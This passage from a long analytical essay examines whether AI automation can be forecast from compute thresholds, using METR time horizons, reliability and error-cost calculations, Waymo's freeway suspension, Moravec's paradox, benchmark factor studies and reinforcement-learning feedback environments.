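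The grading differs too. A program accepts or rejects the output on METR's tasks, whereas a rater may pass a plausible answer with a hidden error, or fail a good one for its tone. Such mistakes flatten the curve, because they add passes among the worst answers and failures among the best. But they would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. Near 50 percent success, raters would need to misjudge about three in eight good answers and three in eight bad ones to turn a slope of 1.08 into 0.27.

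Errors in raters' guesses about task length could have a similar effect. Mertens and colleagues added artificial errors to the lengths and found that the typical guess would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to close the gap. Because the MIT survey has few tasks that take only seconds, they also removed the shortest tasks from METR's original data, but the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the grades and the lengths could each account for part of the difference, but neither is enough alone.

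Finally, the MIT researchers chose tasks that AI had a good chance of completing. They used GPT-4 to remove tasks where it estimated that a language model would save little time, and GPT-5 to reject examples that needed anything besides text. This excludes work such as editing files, using a firm's software or returning to a client with questions, where longer tasks might well be much harder. The flat slope describes text tasks that come with all the necessary information. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones.

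### What an average curve can hide

A flat curve does not show that AI success on a single task rises gradually, for the same reason that a smooth automation function doesn't. Both studies average over many tasks of the same length. If those tasks differ enough in difficulty, the average could rise over years even if success on each task jumped suddenly.

The equation makes this exact. Suppose every task flips, with nothing in between, and the logarithm of a task's difficulty equals the logarithm of its length plus a random amount. If the random amounts follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with a spread of σ orders of magnitude, the average success rate at each length follows METR's formula with a slope of

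s = 1 / σ

The slope then measures how closely difficulty follows length. A slope of 1.4 would mean that half of all tasks are within a factor of about six of the difficulty their length predicts. With a slope of 0.27, the factor would be about 12,000, so length would barely predict difficulty. Both slopes could also come from tasks that all climb slowly, so no analysis of the average curve can show whether individual tasks jump or climb.

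Plenty of evidence suggests that task length is a poor guide to difficulty. In the MIT data, adding length barely improves predictions of which answers will pass. METR found only a weak relationship between length and success when it tried its method on tasks that involve understanding videos.

The relationship between length and difficulty is much stronger for METR's software tasks, but it is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated each task's difficulty from which AI models could do it. They found that difficulty hardly rises with length for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less progress than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The task lengths are also uncertain. METR calculates that the time one person takes is within a factor of three of the true length in 80 percent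 of cases, and that estimates made without timing anyone are within a factor of four equally often.

### Running the same task again

Testing an AI model on the same tasks many times can show whether success jumps or climbs. If it jumps, the model should pass some tasks every time and fail the rest every time, and the next model should always pass several of the tasks that this one always failed. If it climbs, many tasks should have success rates between 0% and 100%, and should stay in that range for several generations of AI.

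METR has data of this kind for GPT-5, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance on every task, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks. The 50 percent average therefore came largely from a mixture of tasks that GPT-5 could do and tasks it couldn't.

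The pattern holds across the 26 AI models that Nguyen and Fithian studied. In 83 percent of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result. Nguyen and Fithian would expect about 60 percent if success depended only on the model and the task's length, with each attempt independent of the others.

That is a snapshot of each AI model, so a task that one model always fails might still pass through a mixed stage before a later model always completes it. The GPT-5 figures give a rough estimate of how long this stage lasts. With a slope of 1.9 and a horizon that doubles every four months, average success on tasks near the horizon rises by about 3.5 percentage points a month, which is equivalent to 3.5 tasks in every hundred going from complete failure to complete success. If 33 in every hundred are in the mixed stage at any time, each spends about nine months there, while effective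 compute grows roughly sixfold.

A sixfold range is much wider than the single point in claim 1, but narrow compared with the million-fold range between the first and last thresholds in Davidson's model and *GATE*. A sharp threshold is therefore a tolerable approximation for software tasks with automatic scoring. The true range is probably somewhat wider than sixfold, because six attempts can miss occasional failures. An AI with a 90 percent success rate will pass all six more than half the time.

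Direct comparisons between generations are scarce. METR published one for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out about two and a half months apart. It covers the six publicly available tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Local research | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression (finding a formula that fits data) | 0% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning for a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
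| Programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Fixing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

With one release, AI went from never succeeding to always or nearly always succeeding on two tasks, while its success rate on a third didn't change. On the other three tasks, AI had already succeeded on some attempts before that release. This is the closest METR's data comes to showing sudden changes from failure to success, but with so few attempts the jumps may look larger than they were. An AI that fails all eight attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 30 percent.

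The last four tasks in the table also come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning optimisation problems. METR scores them as pass or fail, so a result that improves gradually could look like a jump when it crosses the pass mark, much as Schaeffer and colleagues argued about benchmarks. Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this type of problem, and leaving out all the public tasks cuts its 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

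Nobody has published even this much for office work. In the MIT survey, each AI model answered an example at most once, so the data can't distinguish an AI that always fails a task from one that fails it half the time. The researchers could tell these apart by having several generations of one developer's models answer the same examples ten times each, with several people rating every answer. If most examples went from nearly all failures to nearly all passes within one generation, claim 1 would hold for those tasks despite the flat average.

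## How reliable an AI must be before it replaces a person

An AI that gets nine in ten insurance claims right may or may not be reliable enough for an insurer to leave the work to it. That depends on how much a wrong answer costs, how much it costs to catch one, and how often the current staff make mistakes. Claim 1, that each task flips sharply, leaves out all three factors.

### What an error costs

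In the earlier example, a person checks a claim for $6, the AI does it for $0.50, and someone reviews the AI's answer for $1.50. Suppose people get 2 percent of claims wrong, and each mistake that nobody catches costs the insurer L dollars. Ignoring the fixed cost of the system, an AI with error rate e that works alone is cheaper than a person if

0.50 + e × L < 6 + 0.02 × L

An AI that is much worse than the staff can still save money if mistakes are cheap, but it has to be almost as good as the staff if they are expensive.

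The insurer can also keep the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer catches 90 percent of the AI's errors and a colleague then redoes those claims correctly for $6 each. The review is worth its $1.50 as long as

0.9 × e × (L − 6) > 1.50

The table shows how often the AI has to be right for each arrangement to pay.

| Cost of a missed error | AI with a reviewer beats a person | AI alone beats a person | AI alone beats AI with a reviewer |
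|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 52% | 87% | 96.2% |
| $500 | 75% | 96.9% | 99.7% |
| $5,000 | 79% | 97.9% | 99.97% |

Any of these figures could count as the point where AI "can do the task". If a missed error costs $5,000, the insurer starts using AI at 79 percent but keeps the reviewer until 99.97 percent. The failure rate has to fall about 600-fold in between. An insurer whose errors cost less would let its reviewers go much sooner with the same AI.

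Real reviewers may catch less than 90 percent of errors. Fortune reported in April 2026 that Deloitte had given government clients in Australia and Canada reports containing many fabrications, and that a law firm had apologised for a bankruptcy filing that cited cases AI had invented.

### A constant chance of failure

METR publishes 50 and 80 percent time horizons, but not 99 percent ones. It explains that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. Estimates for high reliability therefore come from extending a curve.

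The simplest such curve comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* It assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

An AI with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds at half of all 16-hour tasks and a quarter of 32-hour tasks. If the horizon is h hours, the longest task the AI can do with success rate p takes h × log₂(1/p) hours.

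| Success rate | Share of the 50 percent horizon | Task length if the horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.014 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 83 seconds |

The formula holds if a long task is a chain of steps and failing any one of them means failing the task. It fit METR's early data well, which Ord took as a hint that AI agents were bad at recovering from their own mistakes.

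Published 80 percent horizons are a simple test of the model, because under the model each should be 0.32 times the corresponding 50 percent horizon. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are the ones quoted in tdo.

| AI model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon, predicted | 80 percent horizon, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
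| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 10 min |

Every prediction is too long, and the one for Opus 4.6 is too long by more than a factor of three. In March 2026, METR fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. Lowering GPT-5's 50 percent horizon by 20 percent would still give a prediction of 35 minutes.

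Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026 for a curve with one more parameter:

2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the old formula. When k is below 1, failures come disproportionately early, so the AI does worse on short tasks than the old formula predicts and better on very long ones. Most AI agents have a k of about 0.6. With a 16-hour horizon, that cuts the 99 percent horizon from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds. The type of curve METR uses, with GPT-5's slope, gives between three and four minutes. These last two curves fit the data about equally well. Ord calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain", but 14 minutes is probably too high.

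*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks can produce the same average curve even if each has its own constant failure rate, so the new curve doesn't show that an attempt gets safer as it goes on. Repeated attempts provide a further test. If the failure rate is constant, two attempts at a task both succeed as often as one attempt at a task twice as long. Requiring four successes in a row should therefore cut the 50 percent horizon to a quarter. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, the horizon fell only by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4. That could mean failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, or just that human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

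If an AI's failures cluster on particular tasks, a firm that does the same tasks every week can find out which ones are safe to hand over. It couldn't do that with an AI that had a 50 percent chance of success on every task.

### The human standard

People fail at long tasks too. METR's chart shows that the people it paid succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and a little over 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks. Requiring AI to be 99 percent reliable on a 12-hour task therefore sets a far higher standard than those people met. Claude Opus 4.6 had already done better than they did on tasks of that length, succeeding about 50 percent of the time.

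Human reliability is the right standard for replacing a person, as the insurer's calculations show, but METR's contractors are a poor measure of it. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers with little background knowledge, whereas a claims checker with years in the job knows the forms and can ask a colleague.

Epoch AI tested six AI models on tasks from its own work and judged them by the standard it sets for employees, which is closer to the comparison an employer would make (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met that standard, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

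OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how coding agents perform inside the company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80 percent horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam considers the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. This could matter a lot at high success rates. If nobody could do 15 of every 100 tasks, an AI would need to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Giving the same tasks to the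 companies' own researchers would show how much of the gap this explains.

### From 50 to 99 percent

Mertens and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that AI's failure rate on text tasks halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years. At that pace, going from 50 to 99 percent success would take 13.5 to 18 years, because failures must fall from 50 to 1 percent, which is 5.6 halvings (log₂ 50). The trend in their July revision gives about 11 years, because on a logistic curve failures halve faster once they are rare.

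These data end in the third quarter of 2025, and AI has probably improved faster since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The software rows below use the recent 3.6-month doubling time of METR's horizon.

| Basis for the estimate | Time from 50 to 99 percent success |
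|---|---|
| Text tasks, April estimate | 13.5–18 years |
| Text tasks, July trend | 11 years |
| Text tasks, April estimate at twice the pace | 7–9 years |
| Software tasks, METR's curve with GPT-5's slope | 2.4 years |
| Software tasks, constant failure rate | 1.8 years |

The third row assumes that text tasks sped up as much as Anthropic's well-specified ones, but nobody has measured whether they did. All five rows also assume that the last few failures are no harder to eliminate than the earlier ones. Naam's comparison is a reason for caution about the software figures too, because OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

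For claim 1, the gap between software and text tasks matters more than any single row. At Epoch AI's growth rate, effective compute grows by about two orders of magnitude in the time estimated for software tasks, but by about 14 orders of magnitude in the 13.5 years estimated for text tasks, which is more than twice the range of Davidson's thresholds. If the slower estimate is even roughly right, a text task that needs 99 percent reliability has no useful threshold, and AI would do it under supervision for a long time.

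### More capable but not more reliable

Tests by the firm Artificial Analysis suggest that reliability doesn't rise in step with capability. If it did, required success rates would be easier to include in the forecasting models, because a task that demands more reliability would just have a higher threshold. The firm's AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions that the AI can decline to answer. The firm then takes the questions the AI didn't get right and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

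*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) put this rate at 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4 percent for its Gemini 4 Argon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The following month, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put it at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Carbon and Astra ranked near the top of the firm's general index within weeks of each other, but Astra's rate of guessing was about five times Carbon's.

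An employer might compare two AI systems that each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. One guesses on 59 percent of the remaining 300, and the other on 4 percent.

| Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Questions declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 177 | 123 | 20% |
| 4% | 12 | 288 | 1.7% |

The two models have equal knowledge, but someone has to check all 877 of the first model's answers to find the 177 wrong ones, while the second leaves a person 288 questions to answer and few errors to look for. Developers may be able to reduce guessing without a larger training run. If they can, compute alone doesn't determine when a firm can stop checking.

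In software, an AI's work can also pass every automatic test and still not be good enough to use. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes by whether the maintainer, the person responsible for a project's code, would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), at 49.1 percent. METR likewise found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when it scores the work automatically. An AI whose changes are good enough half the time can save a maintainer a lot of typing, but the maintainer still has to read every change to decide which ones to merge.

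### Driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. Its cars are already much better than human drivers at avoiding the most serious kind of error, a crash that injures someone. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

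People still help with difficult cases. When a self-driving car can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote worker, who might suggest a way round an obstacle while the car keeps driving itself. This costs far less than putting a driver in every car, but it works only if the car detects that it needs help.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, so these failures would not show up in its crash record. Such situations are rare for any one driver but not for a large fleet. At half a million rides a week, a problem that occurs once in 100,000 rides will occur five times a week.

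A fault in a shared design can also affect every car that has it, whereas a careless taxi driver endangers the passengers of one taxi. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that one of the two recalls still had no fix.

Regulation explains only part of the time driverless cars have taken. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020. Arizona regulated such cars lightly, so most of those 11 years went into making the technology good enough, including in rare situations. Regulation accounts for some of the further wait in California, where the Public Utilities Commission didn't let Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. The commission cleared Waymo for freeways in March 2024, but the company chose to wait another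 20 months, until November 2025, before offering freeway rides to the public.

The 2026 suspension happened both because the cars mishandled unusual situations and because California responded with a ban. Waymo then went further than the state required and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets, so the AI was replacing taxi drivers there but not on freeways.

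## Whether tasks can be ranked by the compute they need

If one compute scale orders all tasks, as claim 2 requires, an AI trained with more effective compute can do everything that an AI trained with less can do, and perhaps more. Social scientists call this pattern a Guttman scale. *Towards Ordinal Data Science* (2023) gives the example of a student who can solve one exercise and can therefore also solve every easier one.

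On a Guttman scale, tasks are ordered so that an AI system that passes one task also passes every task before it. Ten tasks allow 1,024 combinations of passes and failures, but only 11 of them fit a given order, because the number of passes determines which tasks the system passed. If one system can check insurance claims but not write letters, and another can write letters but not check claims, no order of the two tasks fits both.

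Real data usually fit a Guttman scale only roughly. Researchers then either treat the exceptions as noise around one scale or look for several scales in the same data. Claim 2 can still hold in a weaker form if the exceptions are noise, but it fails if there are several scales. It also requires that compute drives an AI's progress along the scale. Tasks could have a strict order even if that progress came mostly from better data.

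In METR's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the newer model did not do worse on any task. But the comparison covers only tasks that Opus 4.5 sometimes failed, and leaves out the ones it always passed, where a lost ability would be easiest to see.

### Difficulty and steepness

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, replaces the strict rule with probabilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simple version:

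score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the AI's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the steepness of the curve. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. An AI whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The same formula can describe a single task if the score is treated as the chance of success.

| Steepness α | Success if C is 0.1 below D | Success if C is 0.1 above D |
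|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 52% |
| 10 | 27% | 73% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

As α grows without limit, the curve approaches a step function. The threshold assumption is therefore the special case in which each AI has a single capability number, that number rises with effective compute, and every task's curve is infinitely steep.

If the steepness is finite, the order of two tasks can depend on how reliable the AI has to be. Suppose claims checking has a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1, and letter writing has a difficulty of 0.5 and a steepness of 10.

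| Task | Capability needed for 50% success | Capability needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checking | 0 | 2.2 |
| Letter writing | 0.5 | 0.7 |

An office that keeps a reviewer could use AI for claims first, while one that needs 90 percent success would start with letters. So even if AI capability has only one dimension, tasks have a fixed order only if their success curves don't cross.

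### Moravec's landscape

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose rising tide inspired *GATE*, was ranking tasks by compute in the 1990s. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the computing power that various vision tasks needed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS):

| MIPS | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tracking a white line |
| 10 | Following complex grey patches |
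| 100 | Following roads |
| 1,000 | Rough awareness of a three-dimensional space |
| 10,000 | Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter |

These requirements are for running a program fast enough, not for training it. A 10-MIPS computer could already find objects in clutter, but took about an hour. A thousand times the computing power would cut that to under four seconds.

Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared improving computers to water slowly flooding this landscape. The water had covered the lowlands half a century before he wrote, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

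Seeing and walking are easy for people but hard for computers, while abstract reasoning is hard for people but easier for computers, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* attributed this to evolution. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement encode a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at seeing and walking that they don't notice how difficult these are.

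The 1998 paper estimates that matching the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, takes about 1,000 MIPS, and matching the whole brain takes about 100 million. A person doing arithmetic manages less than a millionth of a MIPS. A one-MIPS computer is therefore more than a million times faster than a person at arithmetic, but has only about a thousandth of the computing power needed to match one retina.

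Moravec's paradox rules out ranking tasks by how hard people find them, but it supports ranking them by the compute a machine needs, which is the height of the land in Moravec's picture. Moravec justified a single water level on the grounds that computers are universal, so one machine can run a program for any task. But universality doesn't guarantee that anyone has written or trained that program. In a 1998 exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec also argued that unconscious skills need terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as processing power.

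Davidson uses the same landscape to picture the effective FLOP gap as a rise in the water level. Language models seemed likely to need about four orders of magnitude less compute to solve some benchmarks than to solve others, which is part of the evidence for the gap's size. This suggests that tasks differ widely in the compute they need, but not that every AI would become able to do them in the same order.

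### Predicting which jobs go first

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) bases a forecast on the paradox. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP by the age of 30, less than the largest AI training runs use. AI systems are also trained on far more data than a person encounters. If people are still better at a task, their brains must be using better algorithms for it.

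Evolution can't have written skills directly into the brain, because the genome holds about 400 megabytes and the brain's connections about 100 terabytes. But it could improve the brain's design and learning rules, and it should have improved them most for skills that are old and strongly affected survival. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is old too, but being good at it gives an animal little advantage when the rest of its species is bad at it.

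Erdil suggests that people vary little at skills that evolution has refined, so a wide gap between typical and top performers with equal training is a sign that evolution neglected the skill and that AI will master it earlier. By this reasoning, the abstract parts of mathematics and research should be automated early, along with software engineering, writing novels and composing music. Erdil expects AI to help senior managers more than replace them. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons should be automated later because it requires dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but they need less dexterity.

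AI has improved quickly at software tasks since then, as METR's time horizons show. Driverless taxis fit Erdil's order less well, since driving depends on perception and AI has already replaced drivers on some city streets. The order also depends on how much training data each task has, not only on compute, so a task could move earlier if someone collected more data.

Earlier rankings of tasks failed when methods changed. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of Frey and Osborne, who predicted in 2013 that computers would take over tasks only where programmers could plan for every contingency. Later learning methods removed that requirement. A new method can therefore change how tasks rank, which in Moravec's picture means reshaping the land as well as raising the water.

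### Whether anyone has tested the paradox

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it would require plotting how hard a sample of tasks is for people against how hard the same tasks are for AI. But AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are hard for people or for AI, but not for both. They seldom mention tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

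Leaving out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, can create a false pattern. If 100 tasks are split evenly among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, human and machine difficulty are unrelated. Without the 50 tasks where the two match, the relationship looks perfectly negative. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* reaches a similar view, that the two kinds of difficulty are poorly aligned rather than opposite.

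Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary argument that reasoning is a separate, recent skill that machines can learn without the older ones. Reasoning programs from the 1970s worked in closed settings with fixed rules and failed outside them. If reasoning does depend on the older skills, no single amount of compute is enough for all reasoning tasks, and chess and legal argument could need very different amounts.

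None of this refutes claim 2, which concerns only how hard tasks are for machines. One of Narayanan's examples, recognising objects in images, even supports the claim, because a lack of compute held that task back. It was a standard example of a task that was hard for AI until performance rose sharply around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas by the 1980s, but the method needed graphics processors, which AI researchers only later began to use.

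### What benchmark scores have in common

If AI has one underlying capability, models that do well on one benchmark should do well on the rest. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula, which gives each model one capability number, to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this number explained 81 percent of the variation on average. The capability numbers form the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

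Another approach is to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* did this with the index's data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) did the same with other sets of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a closely related method.

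| Source | Data | Variation explained by one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but with so few models the drop could be due to chance.

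Krakauer found that one dimension explained 92 percent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning arrived. The 64 percent figure is based on four models, so it is weak evidence at most.

Models with similar general scores have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but several fell short on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's analysis called its second most important dimension "Claudiness" because it was so typical of Anthropic's models. Models with this profile are good at tasks where the AI acts as an agent, but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The dimension was only borderline significant.

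Zhu tested whether such differences matter for economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work. A single average of a model's other scores predicted most of the variation, 77 percent, in models' scores on a benchmark that Zhu had held back. Using three dimensions raised this to 81 percent, but one dimension did better than three with a different family of prediction methods.

But these studies mainly rank models, while claim 2 is about the order of tasks. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on everything, so improving it helps with every task. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want all of it. Coding and image scores would still rise together in the contingent world, but if a developer stopped working on images, its progress on them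 would stall.

*GATE* needs something close to the deep world, because its planner can't change the order in which tasks are automated, even to put more valuable tasks first. Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, where developers choose the order by choosing what to work on, though Epoch AI considers this evidence weak.

### Why ability is uneven

Some recent theory explains how scaling can improve an AI at everything without giving tasks a universal order. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places tasks along a line and scatters "knowledge points" on it at random, where the AI has the right answer. Elsewhere it estimates an answer from the nearest points on either side. If those are at distances a and b, the expected squared error is

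a × b / (a + b)

The error is 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2, and 2 in the middle of a gap of length 8. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80 percent of the distance on the long spans. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80 percent of the distance is still on the long ones. Scaling likewise reduces the errors but leaves them just as uneven relative to one another.

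Gans proves that adding points never increases the expected error on any task. An AI that grows this way keeps all its old abilities, as a Guttman scale requires. But the order in which it gains new ones depends on where the points happen to fall. If two developers scattered their points independently and each AI handled half of all tasks well, the two AIs would have only a quarter of all tasks in common. If claim 2 were true, both would handle the same half. Real developers train on much of the same data, so their models should overlap far more than this.

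Developers also influence which capabilities a model is strong in. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) treats training as a fixed budget divided among many capabilities. Giving more to one leaves less for the others, unless they share enough structure to improve together. On this view, two training runs of equal size could produce different abilities.

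*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) adds that copies of an AI share gaps in ability, whereas people's gaps differ. If each person can do a random 80 percent of the tasks in a project, three people can together do 99.2 percent. An AI that can do 90 percent can do more of the tasks than any one of them, but a thousand copies of it still can't do the remaining 10 percent.

### When a rough ranking is good enough

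The best defence of claim 2 is that an economy-wide forecast depends much more on how many tasks AI can do than on which ones. In the earlier economy of 100 equally valuable tasks with thresholds between 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ effective FLOP, suppose each true threshold is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower than the forecaster thinks. At 10³³, about eight tasks that the forecaster counted as automated are not, and about eight others are automated early. The forecaster is wrong about roughly 17 tasks, but the expected number of automated tasks is still 50.

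Errors in the same direction don't cancel. If a new method lowers every threshold tenfold, the whole curve shifts toward less compute. Errors also don't cancel if developers target the most valuable tasks first. If a tenth of the tasks account for half of the economy's value and AI can do those first, a forecast of 10 percent automation by value is 40 percentage points too low. Mistakes about AI research also have a disproportionate effect, because automating it speeds up everything else in Davidson's model.

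Forecasts of whole jobs are even more fragile, because an employer can replace a worker completely only when AI can do all of the worker's tasks. If a job has ten tasks, each with an estimated threshold of 10³³ and the same tenfold errors as before, the errors average out across the tasks, but the chance that at least one task needs 10³⁴ is 99.9 percent. At Epoch AI's growth rate for effective compute, that delays full replacement by about a year.

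A task that is automated late can delay the full automation of many jobs. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs of ten equal tasks each, and 40 of the jobs include phoning a customer to settle a dispute. These calls are 4 percent of all work. If they need a hundred times more compute than expected, the forecast share of work automated is off by at most 4 percentage points, but 40 percent of jobs could still need a person for about two extra years.

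## Tasks held back by data, feedback or physical access

Claim 3 holds for a task if a large enough training run is all a developer needs to automate it. In practice, developers also need examples to train on and a way to score attempts, and physical work needs a machine that can do it. The claim is close to true for mathematical proof but mostly false for work whose results take months to judge.

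### How a feedback environment works

A feedback environment is a setting in which an AI can attempt a task many times and get a score for each attempt. Developers use these environments for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. In the insurance office, training on one claim could go like this:

1. The developer gives the model a claim with planted errors, and tools for looking up the policy.
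2. The model checks the claim 64 times. Its answers differ because it picks each word partly at random.
3. A program called a grader compares each answer with the list of planted errors, and awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training program subtracts the average score from each score. If 16 of the 64 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
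5. It then adjusts the model to make the choices behind the positive scores more likely and those behind the negative scores less likely.

If all 64 attempts fail, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but at 0.1 percent the chance is only 6 percent. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers, and report that several wanted tasks with a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent.

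More compute can make up for a low success rate by allowing more attempts, as long as the attempts can be scored quickly. Training on 10,000 tasks with 64 attempts each requires 640,000 scores. A program that takes one second per score would finish in about a week on a single computer, while an expert who takes an hour per score would need 320 working years.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* turns this into a rule: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reports that reinforcement learning improved OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 most in subjects with checkable answers, which fits the rule.

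### Mathematics as the favourable case

Lean is a language for writing mathematics in which a computer checks each step. A proof either passes or fails, and scoring it takes no human time.

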